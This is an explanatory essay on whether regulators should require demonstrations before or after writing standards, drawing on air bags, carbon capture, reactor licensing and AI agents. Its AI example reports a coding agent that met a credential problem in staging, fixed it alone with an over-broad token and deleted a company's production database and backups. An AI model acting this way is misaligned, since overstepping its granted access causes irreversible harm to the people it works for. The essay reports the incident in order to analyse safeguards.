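# Demonstration before or after standards in the staged approval of AI deployments

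## What is being ordered: demonstrations, standards and stages

A government that wants to control a hazardous new technology can either require developers to demonstrate it at full scale and then write technical requirements from the results, or write the requirements first, from analysis and tests of parts, and then test each system against them. Regulators of cars, power plants and nuclear reactors have tried both orders. Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Agents that carry out software tasks with access to live systems are a clear example.

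A chatbot only returns text, while an agent can also search files, write code, use login keys and call outside services, as Live Science explains in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some companies let agents work in production, the live systems their customers depend on, while others confine them to staging, a copy used for testing. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in staging when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to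 fix the problem alone, using a token (a digital key) that was intended for a narrow function but had broad permissions. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so they were deleted too, and the newest usable copy was three months old. Nearly all of this comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who had contacted lawyers and had an interest in where the blame fell.

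Suppose a regulator now has to set terms for agents of this kind. It could let a few dozen companies run them on live systems for six months, record the incidents and write rules from what it learns. Or it could rule today, based on what engineers already know about access control, that no agent may hold a key that can delete storage without a person's confirmation. Waiting for the trial means some companies' customers will be harmed before the rules exist, while a rule written now may prevent a repeat of last month's accident but fail to prevent a different one.

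The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator, has faced a mild version of this choice. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims at voluntary guidelines and industry-led standards. But in February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public whether a demonstration or some other product would best help organisations control what agents may do. Their proposed use cases included agents in software deployment pipelines. They also asked how to give an agent only the access its task needs when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, what actions the task will require.

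Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, later said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his centre takes up such work, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST received about 650 responses and then chose a mixed approach. In October 2026 it published ten design tenets, one of which is that an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Demonstrations come next, and NIST will pass the lessons to standards bodies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten tenets.

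### Three orders, and the stages that can house them

Demonstration evidence means results from running a technology under conditions close to its intended use, as opposed to analysis or tests of its parts. A technical requirement, or standard, is a binding rule on what a system must do or contain, with a stated way to check it. (NIST and industry also use "standard" for voluntary documents, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

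A demonstration-first regulator waits for evidence from real or near-real use before setting binding requirements. A standard-first regulator sets requirements based on analysis and partial tests, then tests systems against them. A regulator can also issue a provisional standard, which binds at once but has a planned date or trigger for revision in light of experience.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made a largely standard-first proposal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The paper defines these models more narrowly, as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They wanted a process for writing safety standards, reporting duties so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement, with licences as one option. They also asked for rapid iteration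 of the standards, and for new risk assessments when significant information turns up after release. These last two requests move the proposal some way towards the provisional order, and most real schemes are similarly mixed.

A regulator can combine either order with staged approval, in which it grants permission in steps and allows more exposure at each step once the specified evidence is available. US drug approval works roughly this way, with preclinical research, clinical research, agency review and then a post-market phase. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats drug approval as one of three models for licensing frontier AI, alongside aircraft certification and nuclear power regulation.

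For the software agent, the steps might be ten companies with read-only access, then a hundred companies whose agents may change things in staging, then production. A standard-first regulator would set its rule on deletion keys before the first ten companies start and check compliance at every step. A demonstration-first regulator would run the first two steps with only limits on the number of companies and the agents' access, then write the rule on keys based on what happened. Under a provisional standard, the rule would apply to the first ten companies, and the regulator would revise it before each expansion.

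Demonstration-first regulation can include a cap, because a cap limits how much harm a failure can do but leaves open how developers must build the agent and how well it must perform. A cap is still a binding rule, so arguably nobody regulates demonstration-first in a strict sense.

Releasing one system in stages also differs from tightening a whole regulatory regime over the years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a regime for training frontier models that would tighten in this way. Developers would at first only notify the government of a planned training run, would later submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval in advance.

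### What a demonstration can show

People who argue over whether a company has "demonstrated" an AI system often have different claims in mind. They may mean that the system does its job, or that its safeguards prevent or contain harm when something goes wrong. A regulator also needs to know whether its own test method distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones.

The PocketOS case shows how these claims differ. If the agent had written good code there for a year before the accident, that record would have been fair evidence that the technology works but almost no evidence about the safeguards, because ordinary work doesn't test them. Techzine concludes from the incident that security rules in prompts and configurations do not function as enforceable controls. To learn that in advance, someone would have had to deliberately give the agent a broken credential and a token with excessive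 permissions, then watch what, if anything, stopped it.

A test method can fail separately. If a regulator had tested coding agents in a sealed staging environment, the PocketOS agent might well have passed, because the damage came through a token that reached from staging into production, and a sealed environment contains no such token. To establish that its method works, the regulator would have to check whether systems with known faults fail the test, and then compare test results with what happens in use.

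Little of this groundwork exists for AI agents. The usual tool is an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and lack standardisation, and some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

A developer can therefore be right that a product has thousands of satisfied customers while a critic is right that nobody has shown it to fail safely. NIST's planned demonstrations need to be interpreted with the same care. Its engineers build example systems from commercial products in the centre's own laboratories. If the demonstrations succeed, organisations will know that they can apply existing identity standards to agents, but not yet whether the resulting controls hold against a determined attacker or across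 thousands of companies with untidy systems.

### Full scale, and on which dimension

A full-scale demonstration of a power plant runs the plant at its rated output for a realistic length of time. An AI system has no single measure of scale, because at least four things vary more or less independently: the number of users, the system's permissions, how long it operates and the capability of its model.

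The number of users matters because more users bring more kinds of task and more attempts at misuse, and because rare failures show up only when there are many users.

Permissions set what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the action space, meaning the tools an agent has and the systems it can reach. They can be fine-grained. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes access that is limited to reading certain database rows, lasts only as long as the task, or depends on a person's approval. Software practitioners seem to reason similarly. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they decided whether to grant permissions based on scope, risk, the task and the environment, and they cared whether they could undo an action.

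Duration covers both how long the agent works before a person steps in and how long the trial lasts. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* described agents as able to work autonomously for hours. Practice had been more cautious. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before they needed a human. That figure is already old for this field, but it shows that companies don't necessarily let agents work alone for as long as they can.

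Capability belongs on the list because a result from one model may not hold for a stronger one. With the same permissions, the stronger model may find a route into production that its predecessor never tried. Lawmakers have tended to track capability, usually through a proxy. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that such thresholds determine what developers must do as capability rises but do little to determine who may obtain that capability. A very capable model with fifty vetted users is a different case from the same model with fifty million users.

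A system can be at full scale on one dimension and far from it on another. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, published a survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. The firms used them mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports, so the agents were widely used but had narrow permissions. PocketOS, by contrast, was one small company with an agent that could delete everything. However long the financial firms continue as they are, a regulator will learn little from them about agents that can delete data.

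An agent's permissions can also expand after approval. In a joint letter of 16 November 2026, around the time Meta's personal agent Muse launched in the UK, regulators there told firms to meet the applicable requirements before launch and to assess later product changes against them. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that would let an agent check an order's status but would want a separate assessment before letting it request a refund. The earlier evidence does not cover the product after such an update, even if the update adds no users.

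### Performance standards and design standards

Requirements differ in kind as well as in timing. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, distinguishes rules on means from rules on ends in his *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*. A design standard prescribes means. For the software agent, it might forbid giving an agent any key that can delete storage and require backups to sit on a separate system. A performance standard sets an end, often as a threshold, as Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues note in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*. A hypothetical one would allow an agent to alter something outside its assigned environment in at most one task in 100,000. Many real rules fall between the two.

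US policy has favoured performance standards since the early 1990s. The White House budget office argues that they give firms the flexibility to reach the objective more cheaply, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts. That preference is hard to apply to AI agents, because a performance standard is only as good as the measurement behind it. An inspector can check the rule on deletion keys by reading a configuration, but checking the threshold takes a very large number of trials in an environment realistic enough to include the ways things go wrong. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) urges decision makers to examine closely how they would enforce each alternative, which is especially important for AI agents.

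Design standards have a different weakness because they require the regulator to know which design works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents with systems from the research literature and finds wide variation in how they enforce a user's permissions. Some have no known mechanism and rely on the agent's best efforts. Some use AI guardrails to judge compliance, with results that can vary from one run to the next. In others, AI writes enforcement code in advance from the user's policy. A regulator could probably forbid reliance on the agent's own compliance today without regretting it, but it would want comparative evidence from use before choosing among the remaining designs. Regulators can therefore set a design rule against a known fault before they have the trustworthy test that a performance threshold requires.

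Coglianese's scheme also includes management-based rules, which prescribe a process. Most of the initial standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggest are of this type: assessing risks before deployment, letting outside experts examine the model, and monitoring it afterwards. Because such rules don't define a safe agent, a regulator can issue them before anyone has settled on a definition, but complying with them gives only modest assurance that a given agent is safe.

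### Evidence comes from use

All of these choices are difficult because much of the evidence that would justify a rule comes from use, which the rule is meant to make safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for enough evidence and intervene too late.

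The difficulty of the dilemma depends on what one accepts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) alongside observed harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to uncover evidence about AI risks. That seems right, but it leaves open how much exposure to those risks a regulator should accept to get the evidence.

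Developers can assemble partial evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear regulators already require something similar, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes recommendations to make safety cases a key input to deployment decisions. But a safety case for a new use still needs someone to supply a premise about how the system behaves in that use.

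Staged approval is harder to apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so after release the developer cannot recall the model or enforce caps on users or permissions. A developer can run the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but that trial cannot reproduce what people will do once they can modify the model.

A regulator has more ways to limit the first exposure with the software agent, such as giving it a copy of the database or choosing a company with good separate backups and tightly limited keys. But each of these protections removes one of the conditions under which PocketOS lost its data, so the trial tells the regulator less about companies that take fewer precautions.

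## Requiring a demonstration first: air bags, carbon capture and new reactors

US regulators have delayed rules for cars and power plants to wait for real-world evidence, and they let reactor developers use such evidence to get a licence. In all three fields, people have disagreed about whether the same evidence was enough, often because they were asking different questions.

### Half a million cars to win over the public

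A passive restraint protects people in a crash without any action on their part. In the 1970s the two kinds were the air bag and a belt that moved into place as the occupant closed the door. Only about 20% of Americans wore seat belts, so in 1972 the Department of Transportation wrote a requirement for one or the other in every car into Standard 208, its rule on crash protection, to take effect after August 1975. In December 1972 a federal appeals court rejected the standard's test procedure because the crash dummies were not uniform enough to give objective results, as Chief Judge Wright recounted in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979).

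The 1972 rule also included an intermediate step, an ignition interlock that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Belt use in cars with the device rose above 60% in 1974, then fell quickly to 40% as owners disabled it. Congress banned the interlock that year and gave itself a veto over any later version of the standard that seat belts alone could not satisfy. The department was right that belts save lives, but it lost the rule and some of its freedom to write the next one because it misjudged what drivers would tolerate.

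Transportation Secretary William Coleman therefore had good reason to be careful when he took up the question in 1976. In a notice that June, the Department of Transportation (1976) listed five options, including a federal field test of passive restraints to inform a later decision on a mandate. The department estimated that air bags for everyone in the front seat would prevent 11,200 deaths a year once every car had them, compared with 3,000 for seat belts at the expected rate of use. Air bags would cost about $190 a car and lap and shoulder belts about $60, though outside estimates for air bags ranged from $100 to $350. Coleman did not think technological feasibility was a serious issue, but he conceded that the estimates for passive restraints relied on engineering judgment and laboratory simulation because few cars that had them were on the road.

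A field test could have addressed that weakness, but in December Coleman gave a different reason for holding one. He concluded that passive restraints were feasible and affordable and would substantially increase protection, but he did not mandate them. He expected the public to resist, so he proposed contracts with four manufacturers for up to 500,000 cars, hoping that a demonstration would reduce that resistance. Counsel described the plan the same way to the Supreme Court in 1983.

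This change of purpose matters because measuring safety and measuring acceptance require different trial designs. The department would have needed many crashes, good records and a comparison with similar cars to measure safety. Measuring acceptance would have required drivers who resembled the general public, including people who would never have chosen an air bag, and a figure for how much refusal would count against a mandate. A trial meant to persuade people needs none of this, and a regulator learns little from it because it can't really fail.

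The 500,000 cars would have produced safety data anyway, and that was probably the best argument for them. About 12,000 cars with air bags were on American roads when the case reached court, and they had been in just over 200 recorded crashes. At the same rate, half a million cars would have had more than 8,000. The small fleet's record was puzzling. Five people had died in frontal crashes, though the department's estimates predicted no more than one. Yet only 29 injuries had occurred between 1973 and 1975, when the department would have expected 60 without air bags. Wright attributed the deaths to a small sample and some extraordinary accidents. In one, a tractor-trailer crushed the driver's side of the car, and in another the victim was an infant lying unrestrained on the front seat. That explanation may well have been right, but data from a larger fleet could have tested it.

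Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, reopened the matter within four months. He was dissatisfied with a decision that put off final action for five to eight years, according to the May 1977 issue of Status Report, an insurance industry newsletter. Adams accepted most of Coleman's findings, including an estimate that passive restraints could prevent about 9,000 deaths a year, but he saw no need to wait for a demonstration to change the public's mind. He argued that drivers had hated the interlock because it made them do something, and that passive restraints would work without any action by the driver. In July 1977 he ordered passive restraints for the largest cars from model year 1982, for medium-sized ones from 1983 and for all cars from 1984.

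The Pacific Legal Foundation sued, arguing that the evidence for air bags was too thin, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued over the delay. Nader had already attacked Coleman's reasoning in a newspaper column, *What Kind of Logic Did Coleman Follow?*, where he pointed out that even a former president of General Motors supported passive restraints.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to US agencies, upheld Adams's rule in 1979. The department had run more than 2,000 experiments, and the court held that it could base a standard on experiments but must then monitor experience on the road closely and amend the standard where necessary. The court rejected Adams's claim that the law did not require him to consider public acceptance, because the statute requires standards to be "practicable" and a device that motorists disconnect out of annoyance is hardly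 practicable. But it found that he had given adequate reasons to expect little resistance. Some 65,000 cars already had passive belts, and about 80% of the belts were in use. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Volkswagen had introduced its passive belt as an option, so many of those drivers had presumably chosen it.

Adams's mandate never took effect. A Department of Justice brief recounts that a new Secretary reopened the rulemaking in early 1981. Later that year the department rescinded the requirement, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that it had not given adequate reasons for doing so. A new rule in 1984 phased in passive restraints from model year 1987, but the department offered to drop the requirement if enough states passed seat belt laws. Congress required air bags specifically in 1991, and all new cars had to have them for both front seats from model year 1998,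 more than twenty years after Coleman's decision.

The demonstration was responsible for only part of that delay, since the 1977 rule superseded it and that binding rule did no better once the government changed. The trial might also have missed the worst problem with air bags, which was that inflating bags killed children in low-speed crashes in the 1990s. Such deaths were rare enough that half a million cars might have produced one or none. The court had considered this danger in 1979 and relied on new inflators that would fill the bag more gently at first.

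### How much demonstration is "adequate"?

Coleman chose to wait for a demonstration, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must have one before it can set certain standards. Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, the agency identifies the "best system of emission reduction" for a type of plant, which must be "adequately demonstrated" and reasonable in cost. The agency then works out the emission limit a plant could achieve with that system, as Harvard EELP (2024), an environmental law programme, explains. The result is normally a performance standard, which owners may meet by other means, but the limit is based on a particular technology already shown to work.

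The D.C. Circuit has defined "adequately demonstrated" case by case. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), it allowed the EPA to consider what a technology will be able to do by the time new plants must comply. The agency may project from existing technology but can't rely on a "crystal ball" inquiry. In *Essex Chemical v. Ruckelshaus*, decided the same year, the court described an adequately demonstrated system as reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient and not exorbitantly costly. The emission limit can't be purely theoretical or experimental, but the industry need not already achieve it routinely.

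Later cases left the agency more room for inference. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about coal plants, the court let the EPA count on improvements in design and operation where substantial evidence showed them to be feasible. In *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999), the court accepted reasonable extrapolation from one industry to another, because the EPA had based its nitrogen oxide limit for industrial boilers partly on experience with power companies' boilers. The resulting test requires a demonstration first, but it allows generous room for engineering judgment and sets no fixed number of plants or years of operation.

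In April 2024 the EPA applied this test to carbon capture and storage, in which a plant separates carbon dioxide from its exhaust and stores it underground. It decided that capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide was the best system for existing coal plants that would keep running long term and for new gas plants that run more or less constantly. Both groups would have to meet the resulting limits from January 2032. In January 2025 the agency denied petitions to reconsider the rule in whole or part (Federal Register, 2025).

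After the government changed, EPA (2025) proposed in June to repeal every greenhouse gas standard for fossil fuel power plants, with a narrower repeal as an alternative. The Administrator signed the narrower version on 14 September 2026 and proposed to repeal the remaining standards separately, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. The agency now held that 90% capture was not adequately demonstrated, that its cost was unreasonable and that plants could not meet the limit by 2032, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026). In its fact sheet, EPA (2026) framed the objection as a lack of availability "at the scale and pace required".

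Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the results from two power plants. Boundary Dam Unit 3, a small coal unit in Saskatchewan, has captured carbon dioxide since 2014. Its equipment was meant to capture 90%, but for much of that time it has captured well below that, partly because of mechanical trouble. Petra Nova in Texas started up in 2017 and captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust it treated, but it treated less than half the exhaust of one coal unit. Its owner shut it down in 2020, when low oil prices made it unprofitable to sell the carbon dioxide to an oil field, and it restarted in 2023.

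If the question is whether the equipment can remove 90% of the carbon dioxide from coal exhaust at industrial scale, Petra Nova is evidence that it can, and treating the rest of the exhaust would only require building more units. Two environmental groups, the Clean Air Task Force and the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in their comments on the proposal that the EPA had been right in 2024 to call 90% capture adequately demonstrated (CATF and NRDC, 2025). They added that the proposal did not question the transport and storage steps and that it unlawfully introduced a new test.

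But neither plant has shown that a whole power plant can sustain 90% capture year after year. Many owners would have had to build capture systems, with pipelines and storage sites, before 2032. In a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2025), a group of states said that nobody had yet adequately demonstrated capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disputed the EPA's earlier claim that capture was a cheap and readily available solution.

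The 2024 reading of "demonstrated" seems closer to the case law, because *Portland Cement* lets the agency project from existing plants to plants that must comply eight years later. The repeal has a stronger case on cost and the 2032 date. If so, the agency could have kept its finding on demonstration and changed the deadline or the limit. It also reversed the finding, about twenty months after refusing to reopen the rule, and it had done no new modelling for the 2025 proposal, according to E&E News' *EPA’s power plant repeal could leave some rules in place*.

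The National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that the repeal leaves in force, for now, a 2015 standard for new coal-fired units based on capturing part of their carbon dioxide. The EPA may therefore argue in court against one capture-based standard while still administering another. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute as they did before 2024, so the D.C. Circuit may have to decide for itself how much demonstration is adequate.

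Congress has also restricted the evidence the EPA can rely on. Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the agency may not treat a technology as adequately demonstrated solely because plants that received aid under that act use it. The restriction is sensible, because a subsidy can keep a plant running that no owner could otherwise afford. But capture equipment is expensive and earns little by itself, so subsidised plants are the most likely to try it early.

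### Reactors: analysis, tests or a prototype

The developer of a new reactor has a much better reason to build a demonstration, because it wants to sell the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, also gives the developer some choice of evidence. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.43(e) applies to designs that differ significantly from older water-cooled reactors, or that perform their safety functions by new means, such as cooling without pumps.

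An applicant can use analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these to show that each safety feature works. It must then show that the features work acceptably together and supply enough data to check its computer models. Westinghouse took this route with its AP600 and AP1000 designs, testing their cooling in scaled-down rigs. Alternatively, the applicant can test a prototype plant over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents. The NRC may impose extra conditions on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect the public during the tests.

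This approach mixes the two orders, because the NRC specifies in advance what a safety system must achieve and the developer chooses how to prove that it does. The prototype route requires evidence over a long period, since the evidence must cover "equilibrium core conditions". In a conventional reactor, the fuel reaches that steady pattern only after several refuellings, which takes years.

In April 2026 the NRC opened Part 53, an optional licensing route and the first new framework since 1989, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). It relies less on prescribed designs and more on analysis of risk and performance, but applicants must still demonstrate that safety features work, using a combination of analyses, test programmes, prototype testing and operating experience.

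A further change followed on 22 October, as Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. The Energy Department and the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) can authorize some reactors for research, demonstration or national security without an NRC licence. Under a new paragraph, 50.43(f), a company that later wants to sell such a design can cite information from that authorization as evidence that the design's safety functions work. The company must show how the earlier work satisfies each relevant NRC regulation and account for any change in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind its safety analysis.

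ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants can use analyses as well as test data, which are very different kinds of evidence. An authorization permits a developer to build or run a reactor, so officials may grant it before the reactor has produced any results. The executive order behind the rule covers designs that the departments have tested and that have "demonstrated the ability to function safely", which suggests operating evidence. If a reactor has only briefly sustained a chain reaction at very low power, though, its developer has learned something about the physics of the core but almost nothing about removing heat after a fault. The value of the operating evidence in a future application will therefore depend on the power level, the length of operation and the faults that the operators deliberately introduced.

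Some of the reactors that might supply this evidence were still at an early stage in late 2026. In August the Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate small reactors at military bases. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in October officials were assessing a location at Fort Benning for three of them, made by Radiant Industries. By 23 November the NRC had not yet licensed Radiant to receive fuel at its planned facility in Tennessee. Those three reactors therefore had no operating record at Fort Benning for an applicant to cite.

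Opponents of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that it would bypass independent civilian review. Some pointed out that military data may be classified and that the two departments may accept different risks than the NRC does, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Supporters, including the reactor developer Valar Atomics, considered the usual route slow and expensive. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added a subsection confirming that safety requirements had not changed.

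That answers the legal objection better than the practical one. Under the executive order, the NRC should look only at new risks, not those that the other departments have already addressed. The agency has also lost staff, and one of its commissioners told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced. A reviewer with too little time may accept an earlier finding because checking it would take months, whatever the regulation allows.

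### What the order buys and how it fails

The ignition interlock is the best case for demonstrating first. The department had sound evidence that seat belts worked but did not know how drivers would react to a device that forced them to buckle up. A trial with ordinary drivers might have shown many of them disabling it, at far less cost than a national rule that Congress struck down. A demonstration can also expose problems that tests of individual parts miss, which is why the NRC asks how safety features affect one another. The same reasoning supports trials of AI agents, because a company can test each of an agent's access controls separately and still not know what happens when hurried staff approve every request the agent makes.

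Requiring a demonstration first can fail simply because nobody runs the demonstration. General Motors offered air bags as an option on its luxury cars from 1974 to 1976 and then announced that it would stop, and the fleet of cars with factory-installed air bags reached only 10,281. Companies will pay to demonstrate a product they hope to sell, such as a small reactor, but they are less willing to pay to demonstrate a safeguard that adds cost. AI developers will readily supply trials of what their agents can do, but a trial of whether a confirmation step stops harmful deletions is less likely to happen unless someone requires it or pays for it. The sign of this failure is a rule that waits for a trial with no start date, no budget and nobody named as responsible for running it.

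The regulated firm often controls the evidence from a demonstration. The owner of a capture plant decides how hard to run it and when to stop. Petra Nova closed for commercial reasons, but critics could still count the years it was closed against the technology. Coleman faced estimates of air bag costs that differed by more than a factor of three, and he hoped to reconcile them at a public hearing. A firm could have even more control over a trial of AI agents, because the developer may hold the only complete logs and can update the model partway through. A regulator should worry if it receives summaries without the underlying records, or if the firm can change or end the trial without the regulator's consent.

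What counts as enough evidence can also change. For air bags, the test shifted from engineering to public opinion. For carbon capture, the EPA reached opposite conclusions about the same technology under two administrations. The requirement can also weaken, if authorizing a reactor comes to count for as much as operating it. Some revision is legitimate, since a trial may reveal a danger that nobody had thought to measure. But decision-makers should arouse suspicion if they can't say beforehand which result would lead to a rule, or if they ask for a new kind of proof after receiving the kind they first requested.

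## Setting the standard first: reactor cooling, car emissions and truck brakes

Transportation Secretary Coleman could propose trying air bags in half a million cars before anyone required them. Nuclear regulators in the same decade could not run a full-scale trial of the accident they feared most, because it would have meant breaking the main cooling pipe of a working power plant. They set limits first, made them strict to allow for what they did not know, and learned only later how strict they were. Two other American standards of the period, for car exhaust and truck brakes, also came before the evidence, and both suffered setbacks in court.

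### An accident that nobody could stage

Most US power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes to steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 200 megawatts of heat just after it shuts down. The emergency core cooling system has to get water back to the fuel before the cladding overheats. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. The reaction also makes the metal brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them.

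The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, long treated the containment building around the reactor as the last line of defence. In 1967 a task force told it that a melting core could breach the containment under some conditions, according to *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety. Safety then depended heavily on the cooling system, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

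Commercial plants couldn't supply that evidence. Breaking a pipe deliberately would have risked a meltdown and, even without one, might have ruined the reactor. Waiting for accidents would have taught regulators little, because large reactor pipes hardly ever break. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC counts only a few ruptures of the pipes and vessels that hold the reactor's coolant, all of them small.

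Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned a substitute, a small test reactor in Idaho called the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), in which engineers could drain the coolant on purpose. The original programme was to end with a test that melted the core. But the project suffered from weak management and design changes, and the AEC moved money from it to fast breeder reactors, a different technology that it hoped would come next. When the agency needed a cooling standard, LOFT was still years from running.

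### Semiscale and the interim criteria

A much smaller rig at the same site, called Semiscale, used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. In early 1971 investigators heated a nine-inch simulated core, let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the incoming water, and about 90% of it bypassed the core and ran out through the simulated break.

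The rig was tiny and only loosely resembled a power plant, so the 90% figure meant little by itself. But the result surprised the people running the test, and the AEC was relying on calculations by experts like them.

The agency quickly published interim acceptance criteria, on 29 June 1971. They capped the calculated cladding temperature at 2,300°F and named the models that companies could use for the calculation. The criteria limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities faced running their plants below full power. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the regulator, had approved the draft on 17 June, the same day the draft was dated, as "an interim solution only". In its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972), the committee added that some provisions were clearly conservative (they erred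 towards safety), while others might not be. It judged the whole package conservative enough for interim use and asked for more experiments.

The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the interim criteria, and some opponents wanted all eleven plants then operating to be shut down. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts but not their alarm. A licensing board then announced that it lacked the information to approve new applications, and the AEC agreed to hold a hearing that would settle the matter for every plant. The hearing began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages.

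The critics had a good case. The AEC claimed that its assumptions left a wide margin, but nobody could judge that without some idea of how large the errors in its models might be. Engineers had checked the models mostly against small rigs that tested one process at a time, and nobody had watched a whole reactor lose its coolant. If the models left out something that kept water away from the fuel, an allowance for extra heat might not make up for it. The critics also had grounds to distrust the agency's judgment. Articles in the journal *Science* alleged that the division in charge of safety research had diverted money to the breeder programme and had forbidden researchers to deal directly with the AEC's regulatory staff.

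Still, plants were already running and more were under construction. If the AEC had waited for LOFT before setting any limits, those plants would have run for years without them. The realistic alternatives were a strict standard based on poor evidence or a moratorium until there was better evidence. The AEC chose the standard, but its conflict of interest made it a bad institution to decide. Congress split up the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC.

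### Pessimistic assumptions in place of measurements

The final criteria took effect in 1974 as section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations. A utility had to calculate what would happen in a range of pipe breaks, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe. No part of the cladding could exceed 2,200°F or lose more than 17% of its thickness to oxidation. The rule also limited how much hydrogen the oxidation could produce. The core had to keep a shape that water could cool, and the cooling system had to keep removing heat for as long as necessary.

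An annex, Appendix K, specified how utilities had to do the calculation. They had to add 20% to the standard estimate of decay heat. If part of the cladding dried out during the initial rush of steam, they had to assume it stayed dry until that rush ended. For pressurized water reactors, the most common US type, they had to count as lost all the emergency water injected while steam was still sweeping it out of the vessel. The AEC thus wrote a harsher version of the Semiscale result into the rule, whether or not a real reactor would behave that way.

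Each of these assumptions replaced a measurement that nobody had made. The method worked here because engineers knew that more heat from the fuel or less water reaching it would make the cladding hotter, even though they didn't know the exact amounts. They could therefore choose values at the bad end of the range and reasonably expect the real temperature to be lower than the calculated one.

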